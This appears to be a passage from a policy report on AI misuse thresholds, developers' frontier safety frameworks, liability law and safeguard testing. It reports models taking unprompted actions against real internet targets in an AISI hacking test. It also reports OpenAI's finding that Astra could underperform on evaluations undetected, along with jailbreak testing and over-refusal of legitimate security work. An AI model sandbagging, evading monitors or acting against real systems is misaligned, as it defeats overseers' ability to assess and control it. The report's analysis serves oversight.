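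In practice, this depends on who runs the agency. In 2024 the FTC acted against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce detailed fake customer reviews, arguing that the company gave its users the means to deceive people. The FTC set aside the order in December 2025, concluding that the complaint did not support a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation. A standard whose application changes this quickly doesn't give developers a stable limit.

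States can bring their own cases. California subpoenaed OpenAI in September 2026 as part of an investigation (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued the company on 16 November (Holtzclaw, *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*, 2026). The state alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Department of Justice, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

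The suit concerns OpenAI's own conduct, so a win for California would not make developers liable for every criminal customer. But the state also calls the company a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance law covers harm to a whole community, and states have used it against makers of opioids and tobacco. If the courts accept the theory, a later case might apply it to widespread misuse.

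Victims can also sue for negligence. American courts sometimes decide whether a precaution was necessary by comparing its burden with the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. If a $10 million safeguard would prevent $60 million of expected losses, a developer that left it out would look careless. This test is ordinary cost-benefit analysis, so it is less demanding than Britain's ALARP rule.

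Scam victims would still have trouble winning. They would need to show which model the criminal used and that the theft would not have happened without it. The developer could argue that the criminal's choice was the real cause, and many American states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, cover software. Under them, victims can claim for injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not for savings they send to a scammer.

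### Whether lawmakers should name a number

The best argument for a legal limit on total losses is that somebody already chooses how much loss to accept, usually the company that profits from the release. Legislators answer to the people who bear the losses. They could also apply one limit to every developer, which would address the problem of many small releases that together cause serious harm. The EU's reference rates for payment fraud are a precedent. SB 53 already uses figures of 50 people and $1 billion, so legislators evidently think they can set numerical thresholds.

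However, a severity threshold is much easier to write than a limit on expected loss, because an investigator can count the people injured in a disaster. A court enforcing a limit on expected loss would have to choose between expert estimates that might differ a hundredfold.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report whose lead writer was Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, describes a dilemma behind California's SB 53. Lawmakers who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The law therefore lets companies design their own risk practices, requires them to disclose evidence, and allows the government to check their claims. The American Enterprise Institute similarly considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

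This is a good reason to start with disclosure, but SB 53's disclosures may not produce the evidence needed to set a limit on ordinary losses. Developers must report catastrophes and assess catastrophic risks, so they could comply for years without revealing anything about small thefts. The law requires an annual review of which models and developers it should cover, but the review does not have to consider whether $1 billion in a single incident is still the right threshold.

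For now, a numerical harm threshold seems more useful for triggering reports than for limiting releases. For example, a law could require a developer to file a report when investigators link its model to more than $10 million of losses in a year, however many incidents are involved. A counting error would lead to an unnecessary report or a missed one, which is much less harmful than blocking a useful model or approving a dangerous one. For this to work, banks and police would have to share their evidence with developers, and the law would need to penalise developers that avoid looking for misuse.

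## Writing a developer's threshold

The law mostly leaves AI developers to write their own limits on misuse. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists twelve developers that have published a policy on dangerous capabilities, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. A typical policy names the abilities that would pose a severe risk and the safeguards a model with those abilities needs. How much misuse such a policy permits depends on its wording, which is often vague.

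### The forms a limit can take

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) collects the thresholds that members of this industry body had in force in January 2026. The table compares some of them with those of two other developers: Magic, which makes coding models, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

| Form | Developer | Threshold | What it leaves open |
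|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | OpenAI, High | The model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | How much more attackers could do |
| Capability | OpenAI, Critical | Without human help, the model builds working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" for many hardened critical systems, or it plans and carries out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | How many systems, and how hardened |
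| Capability | Google DeepMind | "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale" | What is sufficient or severe |
| Cost | Magic | Attacks become ten times cheaper | Which attacks, and cheaper than with what |
| Outcome | Meta | Automated "end-to-end compromise" of a company network that follows best practice | How often it must succeed |
| Harm | xAI | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | How likely the harm must be |

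OpenAI used to have a more measurable test. The first version of its framework, from December 2023, included a Medium level for a model that doubled attackers' productivity on key tasks. A laboratory could check this by timing professional hackers with and without the model. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped its Low and Medium levels, explaining that they had played no part in running the policy, and the remaining cyber thresholds contain no numbers. The old test was also flawed, since doubling the speed of one step may hardly speed up a whole attack.

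A cost threshold is easy to connect to crime, because criminals mostly attack when they expect to gain more than they spend. If a specialist would charge $2,000 for the network takeover that GPT-6.2 Astra completed for a median of $168, the model has made it about twelve times cheaper, which exceeds Magic's limit of a tenfold reduction. But the same saving matters more for some attacks than for others. Cutting the cost of a phishing email from 10 cents to 1 cent may change little if a gang's main problem is finding bank accounts to receive the money. Halving the cost of breaking into a bank would fall well short of the limit but could attract many new gangs.

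Meta starts from the result it wants to prevent, which ties the threshold to something people care about, but its testers still have to work out what test score would mean that a model could cause it. xAI's figures resemble California's definition of a catastrophe and have a similar gap. Almost any capable model has some chance of contributing to $1 billion of damage, so unless the limit specifies a probability, it could apply to every model or to none.

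According to the Frontier Model Forum, most cyber thresholds cover models that help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, as well as models that carry out whole attacks by themselves. Many use words such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", so each developer has to judge how much help is too much.

The Forum also considers it an open question how to treat modest help to many novices, as opposed to decisive help to one group. The attacks of autumn 2026 seem to have been mostly of the first kind. A threshold based only on whether a model can defeat hardened targets would not cover them.

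### Why most policies leave out scams

Meta's policy, unusually, has a threshold for fraud: "Widespread economic damage to individuals or corporations via scaled long form fraud and scams." This describes romance-baiting scams well. But Americans already report losing billions of dollars a year to such scams, so the damage is arguably widespread before any new model appears. To apply the threshold, Meta has to decide how much of the damage a model must cause or make possible.

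OpenAI tracks a capability under its framework only if the resulting harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Cheap automated scams might count as new, because that criterion includes harms that criminals could not previously cause at the same scale or cost. But they are not severe enough, because OpenAI's definition of severe harm covers only disasters. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025 for much the same reason, and now handles it through usage rules and investigations of misuse.

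OpenAI wrote a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with Californian and European law. It covers "harmful manipulation", but its examples are influence operations and election interference, and OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. A model could therefore become much better at stealing pensions without reaching a threshold in either document.

This is defensible if the policies are meant to cover only disasters. But they are also the most detailed public statements of what developers will tolerate, and readers may assume that a model below every threshold does little harm.

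### How OpenAI released a Critical model

GPT-6 Astra was the first real test of OpenAI's highest cyber threshold. The company described its decisions in four announcements: *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the *Path to Astra* post that confirmed the Critical rating, and *Safety overview* (2026).

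| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and extended monitoring to all uses of Astra as an agent |
| 18 August | OpenAI reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold |
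| 28 August | OpenAI restarted a large training run that it had held back |
| 1 September | OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient |
| 3 September | OpenAI released Astra broadly. It limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers at first, with access for vetted defenders to follow |

The rating clearly affected what OpenAI did. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored, and a significant number of research tasks were still on hold in mid-August. Some of this was a response to the Hugging Face breach, which also led to the two-week training pause, so the threshold was not the only cause. But the company made a damaging announcement about its own product 27 days before releasing it, which suggests that the policy had a real effect.

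It is harder to say whether OpenAI followed the policy exactly. Under its framework, OpenAI is to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also says in the framework that it expects to update the document before any model reaches that level. In August, OpenAI stopped the work that did not meet its new controls and continued some of the rest.

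OpenAI could reasonably reply that it had only failed to rule out the Critical level at that point, and that the new controls were themselves the standard. However, on 18 August the company still described changes to the framework as future work, and its two September announcements did not mention a new version. The April 2025 text gives examples of safeguards for High models but has no equivalent list for Critical ones. An outsider therefore had no published Critical standard to compare with Astra's safeguards.

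### What decided "sufficiently"

OpenAI came closest to a criterion in its announcement of 1 September, where it wrote that its safeguards must "robustly prevent malicious actors" from using Astra to exploit unknown flaws in hardened critical systems or to carry out whole attacks on hardened targets. This wording covers what the safeguards should stop but not how often they may fail. If a thousand capable criminals tried for a year and one succeeded, a reader couldn't tell whether the safeguards were robust.

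The Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI's internal committee, has to weigh the evidence, and the framework has no formula for combining it. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and may act without the group, but the board can reverse that decision.

The framework also requires OpenAI to choose, for each safeguard, a way of measuring how well it works and "an efficacy threshold", in effect a pass mark. The September announcements included results, such as how often Astra refused jailbreaks, but no pass marks. Readers could see that Astra did better than the previous model, but not whether it had passed or by what margin.

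Independent testers could measure Astra's hacking ability, and anyone with an ordinary account could test whether it refused advanced cyber work. But outsiders could not check OpenAI's estimate of the remaining risk, or how much weight the committee gave to competitors' models in its decision.

Even the Critical rating involved judgement. Irregular, the outside company that tested Astra, never saw it break into a fully hardened target, so OpenAI could have argued that Astra did not defeat "many hardened" systems. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading of those words, but a company with less money or a stronger rival might not.

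OpenAI promises more documentation in its compliance policy. It will write down why it considers the risk of a release acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that justification. Publishing those conditions would help outsiders a great deal. For example, a company could state that its case for release no longer holds if a jailbreak that unlocks exploit-writing keeps working for more than three days.

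But this document has a similar gap. It says OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels and that its cyber tiers incorporate risk estimates, but the published tiers describe only abilities, with no probability or expected loss. The two policies also set different thresholds for severe harm. The compliance policy includes incidents that cause $1 billion of damage, as California's law does, while the Preparedness Framework starts at hundreds of billions of dollars.

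### Why Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold

Anthropic has taken nearly the opposite approach. Its Responsible Scaling Policy never made cyber operations a full category, but earlier versions listed them as a capability under assessment. The January 2026 wording referred to the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the references to cyber operations.

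Williams and Freund, two GovAI researchers, write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the new policy did not explain the change. They suggest that Anthropic may have come to see such risks as unlikely to end in catastrophe. The definition in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) fits that explanation, since it reserves "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". A theft of $1.5 billion would fall far short of that. The thresholds in version 3.4, a version that took effect on 8 July, concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research.

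Anthropic's 186-page risk report of August 2026 followed the same division and had no chapter on hacking. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog post, pointed out that hacking still influenced much of the report. In July, AISI had run one hacking challenge 122 times on several models, with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. In ten runs, the models acted against real targets on the internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, including an attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Largely because of this, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

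The report therefore counted hacking that a model did on its own initiative, but had no rating for hacking that a criminal directs. This distinction has some logic, because a model that attacks strangers unprompted might also resist its developer's control, which is the kind of disaster the policy exists to prevent. But a hospital whose systems go down suffers the same harm in both cases.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts there is an argument for treating cyber risk as "insufficiently catastrophic on its own", but thinks Anthropic needs to deal with it in practice. Anthropic's own conduct supports this. Fortune (2026) reported that the company limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it hoped to prevent devastating attacks on banks, power grids, hospitals and water systems. Some researchers told the magazine it was unclear how much the new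 models increased that danger, partly because older models might already do much of the same work. This uncertainty is a reason to estimate the uplift carefully, which a policy with no cyber threshold doesn't require.

Anthropic set the terms of its cyber releases for particular models, and its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require them. The company offered Mythos 5 by invitation only, through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing critical software. It sold the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5, with classifiers that block a broader range of requests.

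Anthropic also has a Frontier Compliance Framework, written for California's SB 53, which sorts models into tiers of cyber ability. Because the law requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, this one may be more binding on the company than its voluntary policy. But SB 53 concerns catastrophes, so the framework doesn't have to limit ordinary theft. Anthropic deals with lesser harms through its usage policy. It has also proposed a scale for rating how dangerous a jailbreak is because, it says, the industry has no agreed scale.

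Comparing the two companies suggests that a developer can be cautious without a written threshold. Anthropic held back Mythos without one, and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that it has no plans to release a more capable internal model. But outsiders find unwritten caution hard to predict. Thezvi thought of several good reasons to withhold Model 2, including that it might be too dangerous or too specialised, but could not tell which applied. Competitors, customers and regulators have the same difficulty predicting what Anthropic would do with the next model.

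### What happens if a competitor goes first

In its framework, OpenAI says it could relax its safeguards ("adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require") if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

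These conditions are much better than an unconditional right to follow the market. The public announcement gives critics a chance to object. But being more protective than a competitor is a weak condition if the competitor has almost no protection. Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and Britain's NCSC expects open models to match the Astra models' hacking ability during 2027. If that happens, nearly any safeguard would meet the condition.

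The remaining protection would be OpenAI's judgement that overall risk had not meaningfully increased. This has the usual weakness of marginal risk, since several developers could each make the same judgement about the same harm. OpenAI also counts competitors' models as part of the baseline when it makes its ordinary decision on whether safeguards are sufficient, and that part of the framework doesn't require it to announce how much those models affected the decision.

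Anthropic's clause has grown broader. The first version of its policy, in 2023, allowed weaker restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version, the clause applied if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund explain that version 3.0 reversed the default. Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards, which it could lower if other developers did not match them. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will add more if its competitors add theirs or if it has a clear lead.

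If Anthropic is ahead, it promises to delay a model as needed to contain catastrophic risk, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The promise applies to models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, so a model that was exceptionally good at hacking but poor at research would not trigger it.

Anthropic's justification is that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development and the careful ones lose their influence. Williams and Freund consider this a real problem and prefer an honest condition to a promise the company would break. But each developer's safeguards now depend partly on its opinion of the others, which is hard for an outsider to check.

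Anthropic's policy has a feature worth copying. If an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the risk report. The company must also describe what it knows about competitors' safeguards and what it did to encourage regulation. These requirements don't prevent a bad decision, but they make it harder to use other companies' behavior as an excuse for one.

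### Low scores for risk tolerance

SaferAI, the nonprofit behind the ransomware estimates, scored the twelve published policies in December 2025. It used 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse, reduce and govern risk. The policies scored between 8% and 35%. A company that combined the best existing practice from all twelve would have reached only 52%.

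The companies did particularly badly at stating a risk tolerance, since they generally gave no numerical limit. Most also didn't specify a capability level at which they would pause development. SaferAI favours numerical risk estimates, so its criteria were bound to penalise policies without them. A policy's score is also only a rough guide to how the company behaves. But anyone can check the policies for a numerical limit, so the finding that most lack one doesn't depend on how SaferAI weighted its criteria.

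*Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, compares five developers' policies with the EU's code of practice, which calls for "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk". Google DeepMind's policy aims to keep residual risk "at acceptable levels", according to the institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025). An auditor could test that promise only if the company also specified which levels were acceptable.

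Jackson and colleagues, the Berkeley researchers who sketched the phishing network, identified more specific faults in existing cyber thresholds: vague qualifiers, yes-or-no cut-offs and unclear baselines. "Sufficient uplift" is vague, and its baseline is also unclear if the policy doesn't say what the uplift is measured against. A yes-or-no cut-off treats two nearly identical models differently if one falls just short, and treats a model that barely reaches the threshold like one far beyond it.

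Google DeepMind partly avoids the problem with cut-offs by setting an earlier alert level. Its Gemini 2.5 Pro model reached the alert level for cyber uplift but not the threshold itself. The company responded by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards. Alert levels are easy to add, and they give a developer time to prepare before it has to decide whether to stop a release.

### Turning a vague threshold into a test

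A better threshold would specify the task, the conditions, the baseline and the score. In METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), for example, a model reaches the cyber tier if it can solve, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Developers would then have to check users' identities before giving them access to advanced cyber abilities. Two laboratories could run this test and compare results if they first agreed on the challenges.

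METR presents the text as an example, not a recommendation. The text's main weakness for limiting misuse is that it doesn't connect eight hours of expert work to an amount of harm. A developer could do so by starting from a loss it would accept, as Koessler and colleagues suggest.

Take Google DeepMind's wording, and suppose a developer will tolerate at most $10 million a year in added losses from attacks on small companies. Google DeepMind surely means something much larger by "severe", but the steps would be the same. The developer's analysts make these assumptions, all invented here:

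- 300 criminal groups would each spend $1,000 a year on the model, enough for ten attempts at $100 each.
- A model breaks into real companies a tenth as often as into test networks.
- Each break-in costs the victim $100,000.

If the new model breaks into 30 more test networks out of 100 than the baseline model does, each group gains three extra successes per ten attempts in the test, or 0.3 in reality. Across 300 groups, that makes 90 extra break-ins and $9 million of damage. At 34 more networks, the damage would be $10.2 million, just over the limit. The developer could therefore write:

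> A model reaches this threshold if it gains administrator control of at least 30 more of 100 small-company test networks than the best open-weight model available on 1 January 2026. The model being tested runs without safeguards and with the best public attack tools, and each of the two models may spend at most $100 per network.

| Original wording | Replacement |
|---|---|
| "sufficient uplift" | At least 30 more networks out of 100 |
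| No baseline in the sentence | The best open-weight model on a fixed date |
| "high impact cyber attacks" | Administrator control of a small company's network |
| "severe scale" | More than $10 million a year in added losses |

The policy also needs a rule for handling chance variation in test results. Suppose the baseline model breaks into 12 of 100 test networks and the new model breaks into 31. The measured difference is 19, but with so few networks the true difference could easily be about 11 higher or lower. A cautious developer would treat a measured difference of 19 as reaching the threshold. It could also pay for more test networks, which would narrow the range and might spare a harmless model from restrictions.

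Reaching the threshold should have a definite consequence. For example, the developer might withhold the model from unverified users until testers trying to get past its safeguards could no longer produce a difference of 30. The testers would need enough time and skill for that result to be meaningful.

The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that attacks on real companies succeed a tenth as often as attacks on test networks. If they succeed a fifth as often, a difference of 30 means $18 million of damage and the threshold is far too loose. The original wording also depends on a guess like this, but nobody outside the company can see it. If the developer publishes the calculation, an insurer with records of real break-ins can point out the mistake.

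Meta's threshold for scams would be harder to rewrite, because it would be unethical to run an experiment in which people lose their savings. A developer could set an alert level for a proxy, such as how often a model persuades volunteers to install a harmless app after a week of conversation. It could also set a limit on observed harm, such as $50 million a year in losses that banks and police link to the model. That limit would take effect only after many people had lost money, so it could not replace the alert level.

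### A licence to harm or a target to game

A published limit of $10 million can sound like permission to enable crime up to that amount. A developer below the limit might stop improving its safeguards, just as a payment company may see little reason to reduce fraud further once its rate is low enough to earn an exemption. Company lawyers also have reason to object to a published limit, because a victim's lawyer could quote it in court.

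The best response to the first worry is to make clear that the number is a ceiling, and to require developers below it to adopt any further safeguard whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to its benefit. British safety law combines a ceiling with this duty. Without the duty, the worry seems largely justified.

But a threshold without a number still permits some harm. A company can use the phrase "sufficiently minimize" to defend $10 million of losses or $100 million. The fear of lawsuits is a better argument for having someone else set the limit than for leaving it vague, because a company that follows a regulator's number has less to explain to a jury than one that chose its own.

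Gaming is a more serious problem. A developer could train its model on the test, choose a convenient baseline, or put little effort into getting the model to perform well. The temptation is stronger when reaching a threshold has burdensome consequences. Under Anthropic's old policy, reaching a higher threshold could require very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund say this gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had reached one.

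A developer can also change the threshold. Thezvi expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, its developer will move the threshold or find another way to ignore it. Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated research in April and July 2026, and said the threshold had been hard to turn into a workable test. Those changes may well have been honest clarifications, but an outsider would struggle to tell them from changes made for convenience. One remedy is to apply new wording only to models whose training starts after the change, and to publish results under both versions in the meantime.

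The model may also deliberately underperform on the test. In adversarial evaluations, OpenAI found that Astra could do this without its monitors noticing. The researchers had pushed the model to evade monitoring, so the finding does not show that it would do so in an ordinary test. But it is a good reason to treat a low score as weaker evidence than a high one.

Most of these tricks are harder to use if an outside tester keeps the test networks secret and builds new ones for each model. The pass mark can still be public, as it is for a driving test. A vague threshold is easier for a company to game than a precise one, because a committee can change what it means by "sufficient" in one meeting without changing the text.

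Even an honest test becomes less useful as models improve. Axios quotes Anthropic as saying it is less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements. A threshold should therefore have an expiry date, and a developer that has not produced a harder test by then should treat its next model as having reached the threshold.

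## Testing safeguards before and after release

A limit on misuse is useful only if someone can check whether the safeguards keep misuse below it. Before release, developers mostly test how often a model refuses difficult requests. To estimate losses from the refusal rate, they also need to know how criminals behave, and some of that evidence is available only once people are using the model.

### Five layers and their gaps

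OpenAI and Anthropic both stack several safeguards, because each kind misses different things.

| Layer | What it stops best | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | Openly harmful requests | Jailbreaks, and jobs split into innocent-looking pieces |
| Classifiers | Known kinds of harmful request or answer | New kinds of misuse, and text that looks ordinary |
| Account checks | Repeated attempts by one customer | New, stolen or resold accounts |
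| Trusted access | Anonymous use of the riskiest abilities | Dishonest staff and hijacked accounts at approved organisations |
| Investigation | Groups that use a model for weeks | Quick jobs that finish before anyone looks |

*Classifiers* are separate, usually smaller models that monitor the conversation. OpenAI runs a fast classifier on every Astra conversation to detect topics such as hacking. It passes the conversations it flags to a slower model, which checks whether an answer breaks the rules and blocks it if so. Other classifiers monitor patterns inside Astra as it writes, and can pause an answer partway through for a second check. A trick that works on Astra may not work on a classifier that OpenAI trained separately.

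A classifier detects only what its developer trained it to find. Anthropic lists malware, ransomware and stolen data among the things its cyber classifiers should always block, but leaves out fraud and scams that involve no hacking. It says separate classifiers cover some of the excluded topics, but does not say which.

Account checks use evidence from more than one conversation. If an account looks risky, OpenAI can monitor it more closely, ban it, or apply a stricter version of Astra's refusal rules that excludes most dual-use work. These checks and human investigation probably matter most for scams, since a single scam message gives a classifier little to detect.

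### What the refusal tests measured

Astra refused 91.5% of OpenAI's cyber jailbreak prompts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI generated the prompts by instructing other models to get past the defences of GPT models. Half came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, to check that Astra had not merely learned to resist one attacker's methods. The margin of error is about three percentage points for Astra and five for Sol, so chance does not explain the difference.

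The comparison still makes Astra's safeguards look stronger than they are, because the prompts were designed to work on earlier models. Prompts designed to get past Astra's safeguards would presumably give it a lower score. On the other hand, most criminals are probably less skilled than OpenAI's attacking models.

A model can also score well by refusing nearly everything. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, refused 87.5% of the same jailbreaks, but OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a tendency to refuse legitimate requests. A jailbreak refusal rate is hard to interpret without the model's refusal rate on legitimate requests.

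Tests of the whole system, including the classifiers, are more informative. Four outside companies tried to get past all of Astra's safeguards and were told which layer had stopped them. They found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company added protections against them. OpenAI judges a cyber jailbreak's severity by how much forbidden help it produces and whether the model can still write working exploits, since some jailbreaks make a model less competent.

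### From refusals to losses

Estimating residual harm also requires knowing how many attackers try, how often they retry, and what they do when the model refuses. The earlier example of a hypothetical model shows how much these facts matter. Without safeguards, that model would add $70 million a year to losses from data theft, and the tolerable limit was $10 million.

Suppose that each attempt to get the model's help has an 8.5% chance of working, as in Astra's test, that each criminal group needs help with only one task, and that losses are proportional to the number of groups that get that help.

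| What the groups do | Added losses per year |
|---|---|
| Try once, then give up | $6 million |
| Try up to five times, then give up | $25 million |
| Try up to five times, after which half of those still refused get equal help elsewhere | $48 million |

The refusal rate is the same in every row, but only the first row is within the limit. Five attempts raise a group's chance of success to 36% if each attempt is independent. In the last row, $25 million of losses remain through this model with the safeguards in place, and another $23 million occur through other models.

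Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker may learn from each refusal, or the developer may ban the account after the third. Losses also depend on the number of attackers. If twice as many groups tried, losses would double even if the refusal rate stayed the same.

The table could also be too pessimistic, because many attacks need several kinds of help. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes severe harm as requiring a chain of successful steps, with safeguards at each one. If a group needed help with four separate tasks and had a 36% chance of getting it for each, it would get all four less than 2% of the time, and added losses would be about $1 million. But a skilled group might do three of the tasks unaided, so these safeguards should stop novices much more reliably than experts.

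Developers could supply some of the missing facts by publishing how many attempts banned users typically made before the company noticed them, and how many of those users seemed to return under new accounts. A developer's records would still not cover what a criminal did on another company's model.

### A million false positives

Even an accurate classifier can flag far more honest requests than malicious ones. Suppose a model receives a billion requests, of which 1 in 100,000 is malicious, and the classifier catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 9,500 malicious requests and about a million honest ones.

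| | Malicious | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 10,000 | 999,990,000 |
| Flagged | 9,500 | 999,990 |
| Not flagged | 500 | 998,990,010 |

The classifier correctly clears 99.9% of honest requests, but these are so much more common than misuse that fewer than 1 in 100 of its flags are correct. At five minutes per flag, reviewing them all would take about 84,000 hours.

As a classifier gets stricter, it wrongly flags many more honest requests for each extra malicious one it catches. Suppose the developer makes it strict enough to catch 99% of malicious requests, but it then wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. It would catch 400 more malicious requests and flag 9 million more honest ones, or 22,500 for each extra malicious request caught.

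This is one reason to use two stages, as OpenAI and Anthropic both do. A first check that uses little computing power can screen every request, and a more careful one can examine only those the first has flagged. If the second check clears 99% of the flagged honest requests and mistakenly clears 2% of the flagged malicious ones, the system blocks about 10,000 honest requests and 9,310 malicious ones. Nearly half of its blocks are now correct, and it misses only 190 more malicious requests than the first check alone. Real systems may do worse, because an honest request that looks suspicious to the first check will often look suspicious to the second.

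### Who pays for false positives

Anthropic blocks some requests that it knows are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin". With the margin in place, a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary should reach only harmless material. The company set a larger margin for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. On most interfaces, an older, weaker model answers the blocked requests, which inconveniences honest users less than a flat refusal would.

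Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports Anthropic's figure that under 5% of sessions were interrupted. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief found significantly more legitimate security prompts blocked in testing than that figure seemed to imply. Both could be right if the interruptions are concentrated in security work. For example, if security work makes up 4% of sessions but 60% of the interrupted ones, a 5% average means that 75% of security sessions are interrupted, compared with about 2% of the others.

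Reports from security workers fit this pattern. According to SC Media, IBM's Valentina Palmiotti found that Fable 5 rejected anything remotely related to cybersecurity, even reading a blog post, and another researcher triggered the safeguards by asking for secure code. Vaughan (2026), a blogger, counted at least ten substantive complaints about OpenAI's coding tool between April and July 2026, many from people in security or infrastructure. Such complaints show who is affected but not how often, because satisfied users have no reason to complain.

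OpenAI warned before launch that Astra's safeguards would cause "more friction than we ultimately intend". Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards could also interrupt work unrelated to security. ChatGPT users may be able to review a flagged action and continue, but a flagged task running through OpenAI's programming interface stops.

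A safeguard can be worth using even if it produces many false positives. If each of the million false positives in the example wastes two minutes of someone's time, valued at $60 an hour, the total cost is $2 million. The 9,500 correct flags would cover that cost if each prevented an average of $211 in losses. The calculation changes if some users give up and a hospital's software flaw goes unfixed as a result.

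These interruptions also hurt the developer when they drive customers away. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Most victims of misuse are not the developer's customers, so they can't put pressure on it by leaving. Commercial pressure alone will therefore tend to make safeguards too loose.

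### Checking users as well as requests

Trusted access avoids part of this trade-off by using evidence about the person as well as the request. Besides the gain in exploit-writing described earlier, Daybreak Blue raised Astra's completion of red-teaming tasks, which are authorised practice attacks, from 7.4% to 76.9%. Even with this access, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cyber requests, most of which fell outside the programme's purpose.

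The benefits can be large. Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model* reports that Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected users, to find 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, which it then fixed. A criminal with the same ability could have found those flaws and tried to use them to attack Firefox users.

An identity check establishes who opened an account, but someone else may be using it. OpenAI therefore requires individual members of Daybreak Blue to turn on extra account security. The developer also has to keep monitoring use, because an employee of an honest company could still misuse the model.

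Vetting also favours large, well-connected defenders. When Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced the next version of Mythos in September 2026, only a set of US organisations could use it. A small hospital abroad may need access more than a technology company does but find it much harder to qualify.

Trusted access is much less useful against scams than against hacking. A developer can check most of the few people who need to write exploits, but almost everyone needs to write polite, persuasive messages, so a programme that verified them all would have to check the identity of nearly the whole public.

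### What blocking achieves when other models exist

Some of the harm that a safeguard blocks on one model will still happen if attackers can switch to another. This is called *displacement*, and its extent depends on which of the model's abilities the safeguard restricts.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 illustrates a best-case result for safeguards. The classifiers intervened on every cyber capability test, so an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, handled the tasks instead. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 provides no uplift on cyber tasks over Opus 4.8. This holds only for attackers who fail to get past the classifiers, but it shows that a closed model's safeguards can reduce the uplift from a new model to roughly what attackers could already get. Reducing it further would require better safeguards on the older models too.

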